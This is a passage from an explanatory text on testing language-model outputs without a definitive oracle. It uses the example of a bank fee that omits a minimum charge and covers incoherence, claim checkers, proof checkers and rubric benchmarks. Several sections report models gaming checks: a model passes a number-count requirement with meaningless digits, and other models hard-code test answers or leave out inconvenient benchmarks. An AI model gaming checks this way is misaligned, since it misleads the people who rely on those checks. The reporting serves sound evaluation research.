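The method also costs more than a single answer because every repetition costs money. Each answer is compared with all the others, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that reaches the same performance with 41% fewer answers on average.

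### Incoherence in generated code

For program code, comparing meanings is much easier, because the tester can run two programs on the same input and see whether the outputs match. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, have a model write several programs for the same task. They define two probabilities:

- the error *E* is the probability that a randomly chosen program gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input;
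- the incoherence *I* is the probability that two independently chosen programs give different outputs on such an input.

Measuring the error *E*, the probability that a program is wrong, takes an oracle. We can find a lower bound for it without one by measuring the incoherence *I*, the probability that two programs disagree. If two programs disagree, at least one must be wrong, and the probability that at least one is wrong is at most 2*E*. Therefore *I* ≤ 2*E*, so the error is at least half the incoherence.

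Suppose a model writes ten versions of the bank's fee function and three of them omit the minimum fee. On a withdrawal of €100, *E* is 0.3. Two versions drawn at random disagree with probability *I* = 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so a tester who has never seen the fee schedule can tell that *E* is at least half of that, 0.21. If all ten omit the minimum, *E* is 1 but *I* is 0. The choice of input also matters, because all ten versions agree on withdrawals of €150 or more.

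Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on two collections of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. The programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks where some output was wrong. There were no false alarms, which the inequality guarantees as long as each input has only one correct output. Open-ended text, such as a letter or summary, doesn't meet that condition.

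When the programs agreed, the error averaged 19% on MBPP, compared with 30% for all tasks, and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 11%. Agreement thus roughly doubled the odds that a program's output was correct, a much better result than a pass gave in the metamorphic tests.

Generating more programs helped, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task exposed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten exposed 72% and fifty exposed 81%, while the cost rose from under $2 to $44. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, also increased detection on the same tasks from 54% to 81%, probably because the model repeated itself less.

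Incoherence was most useful for comparing models. The researchers ranked the 16 models by how many tasks showed disagreement, then by how many contained errors, and the two rankings were almost the same (correlations of 0.92 and 0.94). A developer choosing between models might therefore not need reference programs, even though the method misses about a third of the faulty tasks.

### Asking for a list, then asking about each item

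James Bach, who drew up a list of typical LLM failures with Bolton, uses repetition differently. He complains that people who demonstrate AI tools show the output once, when they should show it ten or fifty times. *Seriously Testing LLMs* (Bach, 2025) describes a test of how reliably a model extracts information from a text. The tester asks the model at least ten times to list all items of some kind, such as people's names. For every item in any of the lists, the tester then asks the same number of times whether it is in the text. A reliable model should give identical lists and never deny an item it has listed.

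Bach published his first results ten days later in *Serious Data From Testing LLMs* (2025). He gave four models a short text with four recipes and asked for the ingredients of the apple pie. He used three temperatures and two versions of the prompt, and sent 6,310 prompts in all. The longer version added two sentences telling the model to ignore the other recipes.

GPT-4.1 never denied an ingredient it had listed, while Llama denied every ingredient it had listed, whatever the temperature or prompt. With the short prompt, Google's Gemma always listed egg and never denied it, but with the longer prompt it denied egg, and only egg, every time at every temperature. Bach says he can't explain this. The longer prompt made most of the models more consistent, but it made GPT-4.1 slightly less consistent at a temperature of zero.

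An experiment on one small text can't show how reliable these models are in general, and most of them were old even in 2025. But it does show how easily a single demonstration could mislead. Someone who asked Llama only for the list might have been satisfied, and someone who tried Gemma with only one of the two prompts would have learned little about how it behaved with the other.

Bach says he measures consistency rather than correctness. With the short prompt, most of the models also listed ingredients from the other recipes. When they later denied one of those, the denial was correct even though it contradicted the list. A model that listed and then confirmed the beef from the Beef Wellington every time would have got a perfect score.

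### Second versions

Instead of repeating a question, a tester can compare the answer with one from an independently made second version. Davis and Weyuker proposed this in 1981 for programs that have no oracle, and called the second version a pseudo-oracle. Another programmer writes a program from the same specification, and the tester runs both on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. At the bank, another team could write a fee calculator from the fee schedule. If the assistant quotes €2 and the calculator gives €3, someone looks up the fee.

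The method works best if the two versions contain different mistakes. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs do. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Different students had found the same parts of the problem difficult and made mistakes there.

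Language models have much more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

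Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. So a bank that replaced both its assistant and its checking model with more accurate ones would see fewer errors, but the two models would be more likely to agree on those that remained.

A majority vote among several models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on exam-style questions and reported that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but without an answer key nobody could tell which.

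Tan and colleagues give a more hopeful figure. A 70-billion-parameter model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which another company's 14-billion-parameter model made a consistent error. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions both models got wrong, whereas this figure also includes the many questions the larger model may have got right. Tan and colleagues' questions were also open, which leaves more ways to be wrong than three options do. A second model can therefore expose many errors that repetition can't, particularly if it is stronger than the first.

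### How much a second model adds

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of shared mistakes. Two models judge the same claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be their miss rates, meaning the shares of false claims that each accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

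*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the models miss 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5% of the false claims. With ρ = 0.25, which is about what the researchers measured for the models' written verdicts, both accept 2.1%, four times as many as independence would predict. In the worst case, the weaker model shares all of the better model's errors, and both accept 5%. The second model is still worth having at ρ = 0.25, because 2.1% is less than half of what the better model would miss alone.

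The researchers tested 15 models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. Common advice is to choose a checker from a different model family. In one comparison, this lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another comparison, that share rose slightly. The bank would probably gain more by choosing an accurate checker than an unrelated one.

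### Errors that leave no contradiction

Gorbett and colleagues also looked for shared errors without using any known answers. They gave each model pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell this without checking which claim is false. On three sets of claims, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, they found that between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false. From the contradictions alone, they could prove that at least 2% to 11% was false.

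This check missed most of the other shared errors, because a model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which is as consistent as judging both correctly. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the models' verdicts can show how often two models do this together, unless it adds an assumption about which claims are true. If the true claim in a pair were false and the false one true, a shared error would become a shared correct answer, but every verdict would stay the same.

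The same argument applies to every comparison in this section. A second bank might charge 2% with no minimum and use the same assistant. The assistant quotes €2 for €100 at both banks, however the customer words the question and however often she asks, and another model with the same tendency gives the same answer. The assistant's answers are all right at the second bank but wrong for small withdrawals at the first, which has a minimum fee. Comparing the answers with one another can't show which bank the tester is at. The relation about two withdrawals of €50 could catch the error only because its author already knew about the minimum fee.

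## Checking the parts of a text that can be checked

Testers can bring in outside facts, such as the minimum fee, more systematically by checking an answer piece by piece. A program can often check whether the reply gives an amount in euros, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the fee schedule supports each statement, even though no program can decide whether the answer as a whole is good. Each of these checks is a partial oracle, so passing one settles only that point.

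If a reply has to pass every check, the overall miss rate is no higher than that of the best single check. But false alarms add up, so five checks that each reject 2% of acceptable replies could together reject as many as 10%.

Suppose the assistant's full reply is: "Withdrawing €100 abroad costs €2. We charge 2% of the amount. The fee appears on your next statement." The first sentence is wrong and the other two are true.

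### Length, format and required fields

Form is the easiest thing to check. A program can count words, look for a required phrase or test whether a reply has all the fields that another program needs. Such checks use very few resources and always give the same result on the same text. The bank might require fewer than 50 words and at least one amount in euros. The assistant's reply passes, but it would also pass if it gave the wrong fee, such as €50.

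Developers use such checks to measure how well models follow instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known benchmark of this kind. Its roughly 500 prompts contain 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. A harder successor, IFBench, has 58 types, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). Another benchmark, AgentIF, takes 707 instructions from 50 real applications. *SEIF* (2026) reports an average of 11.9 requirements per instruction, which AgentIF checks with language models as well as code.

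A model can meet every formal requirement without answering the question. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. It wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks from the format check. Three LLM judges gave this reply an average of 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's reply to the same request without the five-number requirement. Among the leading models in the study, those that met more of the formal requirements tended to give worse answers.

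Using these checks as a training reward can make the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained small models in five set-ups. The share of prompts whose requirements the models met rose from 27% to 45% on average, but the quality of their answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. An LLM judge gave the quality scores, but a reader can see without one that five numbers don't explain anything.

One remedy is to check the content along with the form. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) presents LIFT-Bench, a benchmark in which models write a document, usually from an outline with separate requirements for each section. One section on ice hockey has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and explain how the world championships began. Code can count the uses of "tournament", while an LLM judge checks the history. A document with perfect formatting and no real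 content scores close to zero.

The strongest models averaged about 0.95 out of 1 on tasks with an outline, but no model scored above 0.85 on any set of tasks where the requirements applied to the whole text. A check that covers content is also less reliable than a word count. The judge's F1 score against human verdicts was 0.73, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

### Running code and repeating calculations

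If the output is a program, a tester can run it. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) recommends giving coding agents as many tools as possible that automatically check their work. He considers individual test cases weak, even in large numbers. His example is a compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote to translate C programs into machine instructions. The compiler passed a large, demanding test suite but still had 34 bugs that made it produce wrong instructions. Regehr says two tools that generate random test programs would have exposed them.

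He has also seen models leave out inconvenient benchmarks and write the answers to specific tests into a program. One defence is to combine checks so that a shortcut that passes one fails another. Regehr had OpenAI's Codex write compiler routines that work out, before a program runs, what is certain about a value in it. Such a routine can avoid errors by never concluding anything, and it can easily look precise if it is allowed to be wrong. Codex had to satisfy one tool that tested for wrong conclusions and another that measured precision, so neither shortcut worked. The routines were better than any that Regehr had seen in real compilers or in his group's earlier work.

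Ordinary text often contains calculations that a program can repeat. For the bank's reply, it would confirm that 2% of €100 is €2. The check catches the mistake only if it runs the bank's actual rule:

```python
max(3, 0.02 * amount)
```

This gives €3. A developer can use that line to check thousands of quoted fees, but somebody has to look up the minimum in the fee schedule first.

Regehr knows of no good automatic check for a program's overall structure, needless complexity or the polish of its screens. Automatic tools also miss some security faults. He concludes that code from current agents is generally unsuitable where those qualities matter.

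### Looking up each claim

A biography or a piece of advice can't be run, but it consists of statements that someone can look up. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this into a score:

1. Split the text into short claims that each contain one piece of information.
2. Look for evidence on each claim in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Decide whether the source supports the claim.
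4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported claims in its replies, excluding questions it declined to answer. Min and colleagues score claims rather than whole sentences because a sentence can mix supported and unsupported information, as 40% of ChatGPT's sentences did in their study.

Three models wrote biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Where two annotators labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the model. The checking cost $4 per biography. An automated version then estimated the average scores with an error of less than 2%. But an average can be accurate even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted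 and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out.

The bank's reply contains three claims. The fee schedule contradicts the first. If it supports the other two, the reply scores 2/3, or 67%. To reject the first claim, the checker has to find both the 2% charge and the €3 minimum and apply them to €100. If its search returns only the line about 2%, it will probably accept all three claims and score the reply 100%.

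Splitting a text into claims is fairly reliable. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 claims that a model extracted from 15 replies. One claim misrepresented the reply, and the model missed three others.

Checking a claim is harder when the model must also find the right evidence. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had six models check claims from LLM answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The models had to decide whether the evidence supported a claim, refuted it or left it open. They scored between 0.69 and 0.77 out of 1 when given the decisive passage, and between 0.46 and 0.71 when they had to find it among extracts from up to ten web pages.

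The researchers also gave the models the question and the full reply that each claim came from. The two commercial models' results changed little, but the four smaller open models did much worse. One of them labelled 54% of claims as supported when given only the claim and the passage, and 93% when given the extra text, although its instructions said to judge only the claim. The surrounding text seems able to bias a model's judgement as well as a human reader's.

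### How far claim checkers agree with people

Several newer methods build on FActScore. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) lists SAFE (2024), which looks for evidence with a search engine; VeriFact (2025), which adds lists of facts that a reply should contain; and FaStFact (2025), which works faster and gathers stronger evidence. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and checks each against web search results.

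*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared VeriScore's automatic verdicts with human verdicts on 300 claims. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Where both people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

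Suppose a checker with that record accepts 100 claims and rejects another 100. Unsupported claims make up 3 of those it accepts and 65 of those it rejects, so its miss rate is 3/68, or about 4%. Supported claims make up the other 97 and 35, so its false alarm rate is 35/132, or about 27%. Human readers of fluent text tend to make the opposite error and accept unsupported claims. A bank could use such a checker to decide which claims its staff should look at, as long as it can tolerate the false alarms.

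These rates measure how well VeriScore judges claims against evidence, but the evidence may be incomplete or wrong. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subjects' Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the scores for long replies fell by about 20 percentage points and the ranking of the models changed. Because the score depends on the source, Min and colleagues define it relative to a particular one. If the bank's checker uses last year's fee schedule, it can mark every claim in a reply as supported even though the reply is now wrong.

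Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they recorded a date for each verdict. Three people checked each claim, at about $7.50 per claim.

### Proof checkers

Mathematical proofs have the strictest automatic check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify, a person or a model states a theorem and supplies a proof. Lean then checks whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Unless Lean has a bug or the proof relies on an unsound extra assumption, an accepted proof establishes the theorem exactly as written.

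Lean can't tell whether that theorem is the one its author meant to prove. The bank's faulty fee function, with amounts in cents, shows the difference:

```lean
def fee (cents : Nat) : Nat := cents * 2 / 100

theorem fee_is_two_percent (cents : Nat) :
    fee cents = cents * 2 / 100 := rfl
```

Lean accepts this proof because the function does charge 2%. The theorem's expected result comes from the code, as it did in the generated test that recorded €2 as the correct fee. If the theorem were that the fee is never below 300 cents, nobody could prove it for this function. The attempt would fail at a withdrawal of €100, and the developer would discover the missing minimum.

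A theorem can also be true only because it covers no cases. Lean would accept a proof that the fee is €3 for every withdrawal that is both below €100 and above €200, whatever the function does, because there are no such withdrawals. Someone who knows what should be proved therefore still has to read the statement and its definitions, though this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

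Failing to prove something is weaker evidence than proving it. Lean may reject a proof because of a small gap that the author could repair, so a rejection doesn't show that the theorem is false.

### What the checks catch and miss

The table below shows how the checks deal with the missing minimum. The last two rows are about the function that calculates the fee, because Lean can't check the reply itself.

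| Check | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Fewer than 50 words, with an amount in euros | Passes |
| Calculation | 2% of €100 is €2 | Passes |
| Execution | The fee matches a function with the minimum | Fails |
| Claims | The line about 2% supports the reply | Passes |
| Claims | The whole fee section supports the reply | Fails |
| Proof | The function always charges 2% | Proof accepted |
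| Proof | The function never charges less than €3 | No proof possible |

The checks that catch the error are exactly those that use the €3 minimum, so the choice of technique matters less than whether somebody has supplied the right fact.

Omissions are hard to catch with any of these methods. If the assistant had written only "We charge 2% of the amount", the fee schedule would have supported every claim, and the customer would have worked out the €2 himself. FActScore measures the share of a reply's claims that are supported, so a model can raise its score by writing less. In Amatya and colleagues' comparison, the model with the highest share of supported claims in its biographies wrote one-sentence replies with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

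VeriScore can also reward replies for making more supported claims. It divides the number of supported claims by a target number *K*, up to a maximum of 1, and combines the result with the share of claims that are supported. This penalises very short replies, but any supported claim counts towards the target, whether or not the customer needed it. Changing *K* could move the combined score by more than 0.1 for identical replies.

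Irrelevant claims can therefore hide an error. If the assistant added ten true statements about branch opening hours to its wrong fee, the reply would score 10/11, or 91%. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long replies. When they stopped counting these claims as supported, the scores fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and by 11 to 15 points for other questions. Those drops may be too large, because their filter for irrelevant claims also removed some relevant ones.

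Giving every claim equal weight hides which ones matter. Only a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' collection directly answered the question. All six models checked these less accurately than the supplementary claims, by 4 to 12 percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant for only three models. A tester can give the important points more weight, as many rubrics do, but someone must first decide which points are important.

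A program can't check most aspects of tone. It can reject a reply that contains a swear word, but it can't determine whether an apology will sound sincere to the customer.

### Judging one output or many

Each check so far gives a verdict on one output, but the bank needs a verdict on an assistant whose answers vary. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2026) calls a check on a single output an atomic oracle. An aggregated oracle applies an atomic oracle many times and combines the results into one verdict.

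The tester can get the repetitions by asking the same question again, rewording it, or switching to another model or setting. If the atomic oracle is unreliable, such as an LLM judge, the tester can also have it assess the same output several times. Metamorphic testing is a simple aggregated oracle, because its verdict depends on several related outputs. Semantic entropy also needs several outputs, but it measures only how much they vary.

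The tester then needs a rule for combining the results:

- A strict rule fails the system if any run fails. The bank might use it for fees or for disclosing another customer's data.
- A threshold rule allows some failures, for example by requiring 95 polite replies out of 100.
- A distributional rule reports how often and how badly the system fails, without reducing this to pass or fail.

Some results can also count for more than others, such as those from a more reliable judge or a more serious case.

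Dobslaw and colleagues use an agent that operates Android apps to show why a single run can mislead. They asked it to create a set of flashcards called "Computer Science", ten times with each of two models that are now old. It succeeded nine times with GPT-4o and once with GPT-3.5, so a tester who ran each version once could have seen GPT-4o fail or GPT-3.5 succeed. The researchers also examined six popular open-source tools for testing LLM applications, and none had an explicit way to combine repeated runs of the same test into a verdict.

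### What a run without failures can rule out

Let *p* be the share of runs in which the assistant fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that *n* of them all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* successes, the tester can ask how high *p* could be before such a clean result became unlikely, say with a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

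| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bank therefore learns almost nothing about the assistant from one good answer. Even a system that failed 94 times out of 100 would pass a single test more than 5% of the time. For larger numbers of runs with no failures, the bound is about 3/*n*. Any failures raise it, so the agent that succeeded nine times out of ten could still have a failure rate of 39% by the same standard.

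The formula holds only if the tester notices every failure. With a miss rate of *m*, the tester sees a failure in a run with probability *p*(1 − *m*), and so has to divide the bound by 1 − *m*. The colleague who read thirty answers and noticed nothing wrong could claim a bound of 9.5% if he never missed an error. The bound rises to 16% with *m* = 0.4 and to 32% with *m* = 0.7, while with *m* = 1 reading the thirty answers gives no upper bound on the failure rate.

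The bound also applies only to the kind of question the tester asked. Three hundred correct answers about withdrawals of €200 don't show whether answers about withdrawals of €100 are correct. If the bank wants a figure for all its customers, it has to draw the test questions at random from the questions customers ask, and repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

To show that fewer than one fee in 1,000 is wrong, the bank would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors. This is practical only with an automatic check, such as the one-line fee rule.

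### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much consistency changes the results of current models. The paper contrasts AI's recent successes in advanced mathematics with its failures on tasks such as counting the mugs in a picture. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill with small changes, such as different names or colours, and the correct answer may change too. The researchers ran each question six times on 18 models.

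On a single try, the five best models were right on 96% to 98% of questions. The stricter measure estimates how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a group four times. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got the same question right four times running in 97.5% of cases, so repeating a question revealed little that the first answer hadn't. The score fell to 92.4% only when the model also had to get the three related questions right. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the errors cluster on certain questions. A tester with time for 16 runs may learn more from varying the question than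 from repeating it.

In most of the failed groups, only one question caused trouble, and different models often failed on the same one. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and ignored a changed detail, or accepted a false premise. In the same way, an assistant could rely on what banks usually charge and overlook an unusual minimum.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable these models are in everyday use. Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the best models did better on questions without pictures. People answered the first question of each group correctly 91% of the time on a single try.

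The bank could build a similar group for its fee rule by asking about €60, €100, €140 and €200 four times each, in different words. An assistant that ignores the minimum would fail on the first three amounts. Even 16 correct answers would rule out only failure rates above 17% for questions like these.

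## Reference answers and rubrics

A tester who can't list every acceptable reply can still write one good reply, called a reference answer, or a list of what a good reply should do, called a rubric. A reviewer can then compare the output with either one. Neither is as strict as an expected result, because a reply can differ from the reference answer and still be right, or meet the whole rubric and still be bad.

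### Counting shared words

Researchers in translation and summarisation have scored outputs against reference answers for more than twenty years. BLEU (2002) measures how many of the short word sequences in a machine translation also occur in a human translation. ROUGE (2004) similarly counts the words, word sequences and word pairs that a machine's summary shares with human-written summaries.

Suppose the bank's reference answer is "The fee is €3". The wrong reply "The fee is €2" shares three of its four words with it, while the right reply "You will pay three euros" shares none. Any pass mark low enough to accept the right reply also accepts the wrong one. The bank could add "You will pay three euros" as a second reference, but the wrong reply would still match three of the four words in the first, and the bank would always have other correct wordings to add.

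Overlap scores take little compute, and chance differences in wording partly cancel out over thousands of outputs. An average score can therefore help rank two systems even when the score of a single reply means little.

Later scores compare meanings instead of spellings. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) used a language model to turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. Words with similar uses get similar numbers, so "pay" can count as close to "fee". This score matched human judgements better than existing scores did on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. In the survey *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) agree that such scores handle different wordings better, but they cite stress tests in which the scores failed to detect some errors.

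An embedding score would give the correct answer "You will pay three euros" some of the credit it deserves. But it would probably still rate the incorrect answer "The fee is €2" very highly, because "€2" and "€3" appear in similar contexts.

A reference answer is more useful when the grader can see it. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six inexpensive models marked the same answers with different amounts of guidance. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their reliability was 0.880 with a full rubric, 0.888 with only the official answer, and 0.628 with neither. For a question with a definite answer, such as a fee, a good reference may be all that a grader needs.

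A grader can be consistent without showing which answers are better, though, for example by giving every answer 0.85. On questions without a rubric, these models gave nearly every answer much the same mark.

### From criteria to a score

A rubric splits quality into criteria that a grader can answer with yes or no. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the reply should do and negative for something it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, and let *g*ₖ be 1 if the criterion holds for the reply and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

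(Σ₊ *w*ₖ*g*ₖ + Σ₋ |*w*ₖ|(1 − *g*ₖ)) / Σ |*w*ₖ|,

where Σ₊ covers the criteria with positive weights and Σ₋ those with negative ones. A reply earns points for each good thing it does and each bad thing it avoids.

Here is a rubric for the question about withdrawing €100, applied to two replies. The wrong reply is the assistant's full reply: "Withdrawing €100 abroad costs €2. We charge 2% of the amount. The fee appears on your next statement." The right reply is "You will pay three euros."

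| Criterion | Weight | Wrong reply | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the fee is €3 | +5 | No | Yes |
| Says that a minimum charge applies | +2 | No | No |
| Mentions the 2% rate | +1 | Yes | No |
| Uses fewer than 50 words | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| States a wrong fee | −5 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 14, ignoring signs. The wrong reply scores (1 + 1)/14, or 14%, and the right one (5 + 1 + 5)/14, or 79%. Without the penalty and with equal weights, both replies would meet two criteria out of four and tie at 50%. The gap between the scores therefore comes from the weights and the penalty, which are based on somebody's opinion of what matters.

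The scoring formula also affects the result. Suppose the assistant replies, "Please ask at your branch." This meets only the word limit but avoids the penalty, so it scores (1 + 5)/14, or 43%. Another common method adds the weights of all criteria that hold, including negative ones, and divides by the total positive weight, 9. The evasive reply then scores 11%, the right one 67% and the wrong one −33%. With a pass mark of 40%, the evasive reply would pass under the first formula and fail under the second.

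The first line of this rubric is an ordinary expected result, which somebody had to look up in the fee schedule. The other lines describe qualities that many different replies could have.

### Who writes the criteria

Writing good criteria takes experts a long time, so benchmark designers often have a model draft them first. For *Xpertbench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. Experts then rewrote the criteria and weighted each from 1 to 10, and at least one more expert in the field reviewed the result. Senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks.

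For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 candidate criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight criteria. The designers later adapted the tasks and rubrics again without another human review, so the experts didn't approve all of the final wording.

Criteria can also be too strict for an open-ended task. *LifeSearch* (2026) uses 4,014 criteria written by experts, about 20 for each task. Its criteria for recommendations are whether a report compares the options in depth and respects the user's constraints, so a report can recommend a different product from the one the expert had in mind and still get full marks.

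### HealthBench and its graders

The best-known rubric benchmark is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test how models answer questions about health. A model writes the next reply in a conversation with a patient or a clinician, and a grader checks the reply against criteria that physicians wrote, some with positive points and some with negative ones. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Between them, the physicians had 26 kinds of medical training and spoke 49 languages, according to *TheraAgent* (2026).

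*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that the best models doubled their average score within a year, but their worst-case results were about a third lower. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. These were 2025 models, but the gap is a reason to look at more than the average score.

OpenAI also had physicians grade replies to see how often they agreed with each other. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, which 186 of the physicians made using 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Usually two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

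The physicians agreed in the other 77.5% of cases, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. The physicians' actual agreement was a little over a third of the way from that 65% to 100%. OpenAI's own analysis found 55% to 75% agreement, both among physicians and between physicians and the model used for automatic grading.

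The particular case and chance together accounted for 81.8% of the variation in verdicts, the choice of criterion for 15.8%, and who was grading for only 2.4%, so strict and lenient graders weren't the main problem. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the share of split cases by 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty and the wording of the criteria also explained little.

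Borgohain and Mariathas found one cause of disagreement that a benchmark designer could address. When a conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. At the bank, a customer might ask about a withdrawal without saying which card he has. One reviewer would accept "€3", and another would want the assistant to ask about the card first. The bank could prevent that disagreement by adding the card to the test question. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain.

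Such disagreement is tolerable when comparing two models over thousands of criteria, because much of it averages out. A verdict on one reply is much less certain, especially if only one physician gave it.

### Criteria that are easy to tick

A grader can quickly check whether a text has an introduction or mentions a side effect, but judging whether its argument is good takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. *Autorubric* (2026) reports disagreement on 27.9% of verdicts about critical analysis, compared with 21.5% for verdicts about whether a text mentions something. The gap is modest, but a score can depend on the easy criteria if most texts differ only on those.

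This seems to have happened in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026). Three students of Korean language and literature marked 30 essays with a 100-point rubric, and they gave higher totals to the essays by language models than to those by school students. The language models' essays gained their advantage on formal criteria, where most marks were close to the maximum. The school students' essays did as well or better on three other criteria, but the markers agreed only weakly about those. The study concludes that the higher totals reflect the rubric's criteria rather than stronger writing in every respect.

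Graders also tick criteria that a text hasn't met. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 verdicts in which a grading model gave credit that three stronger models all refused:

- In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some.
- In 35%, the grader credited something that the reply had left out or only implied.
- In 29%, the reply made a related but different point, or was merely on the right topic.

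If the bank's rubric had a single line for "mentions the 2% rate and the minimum charge", a grader might tick it for a reply that mentions only the 2%. Separate lines avoid this but can make the rubric too long. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial work, does not split everything into single facts because complex tasks would have needed more than 1,000 criteria. Its rubrics have between 38 and 49.

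### What a rubric leaves out

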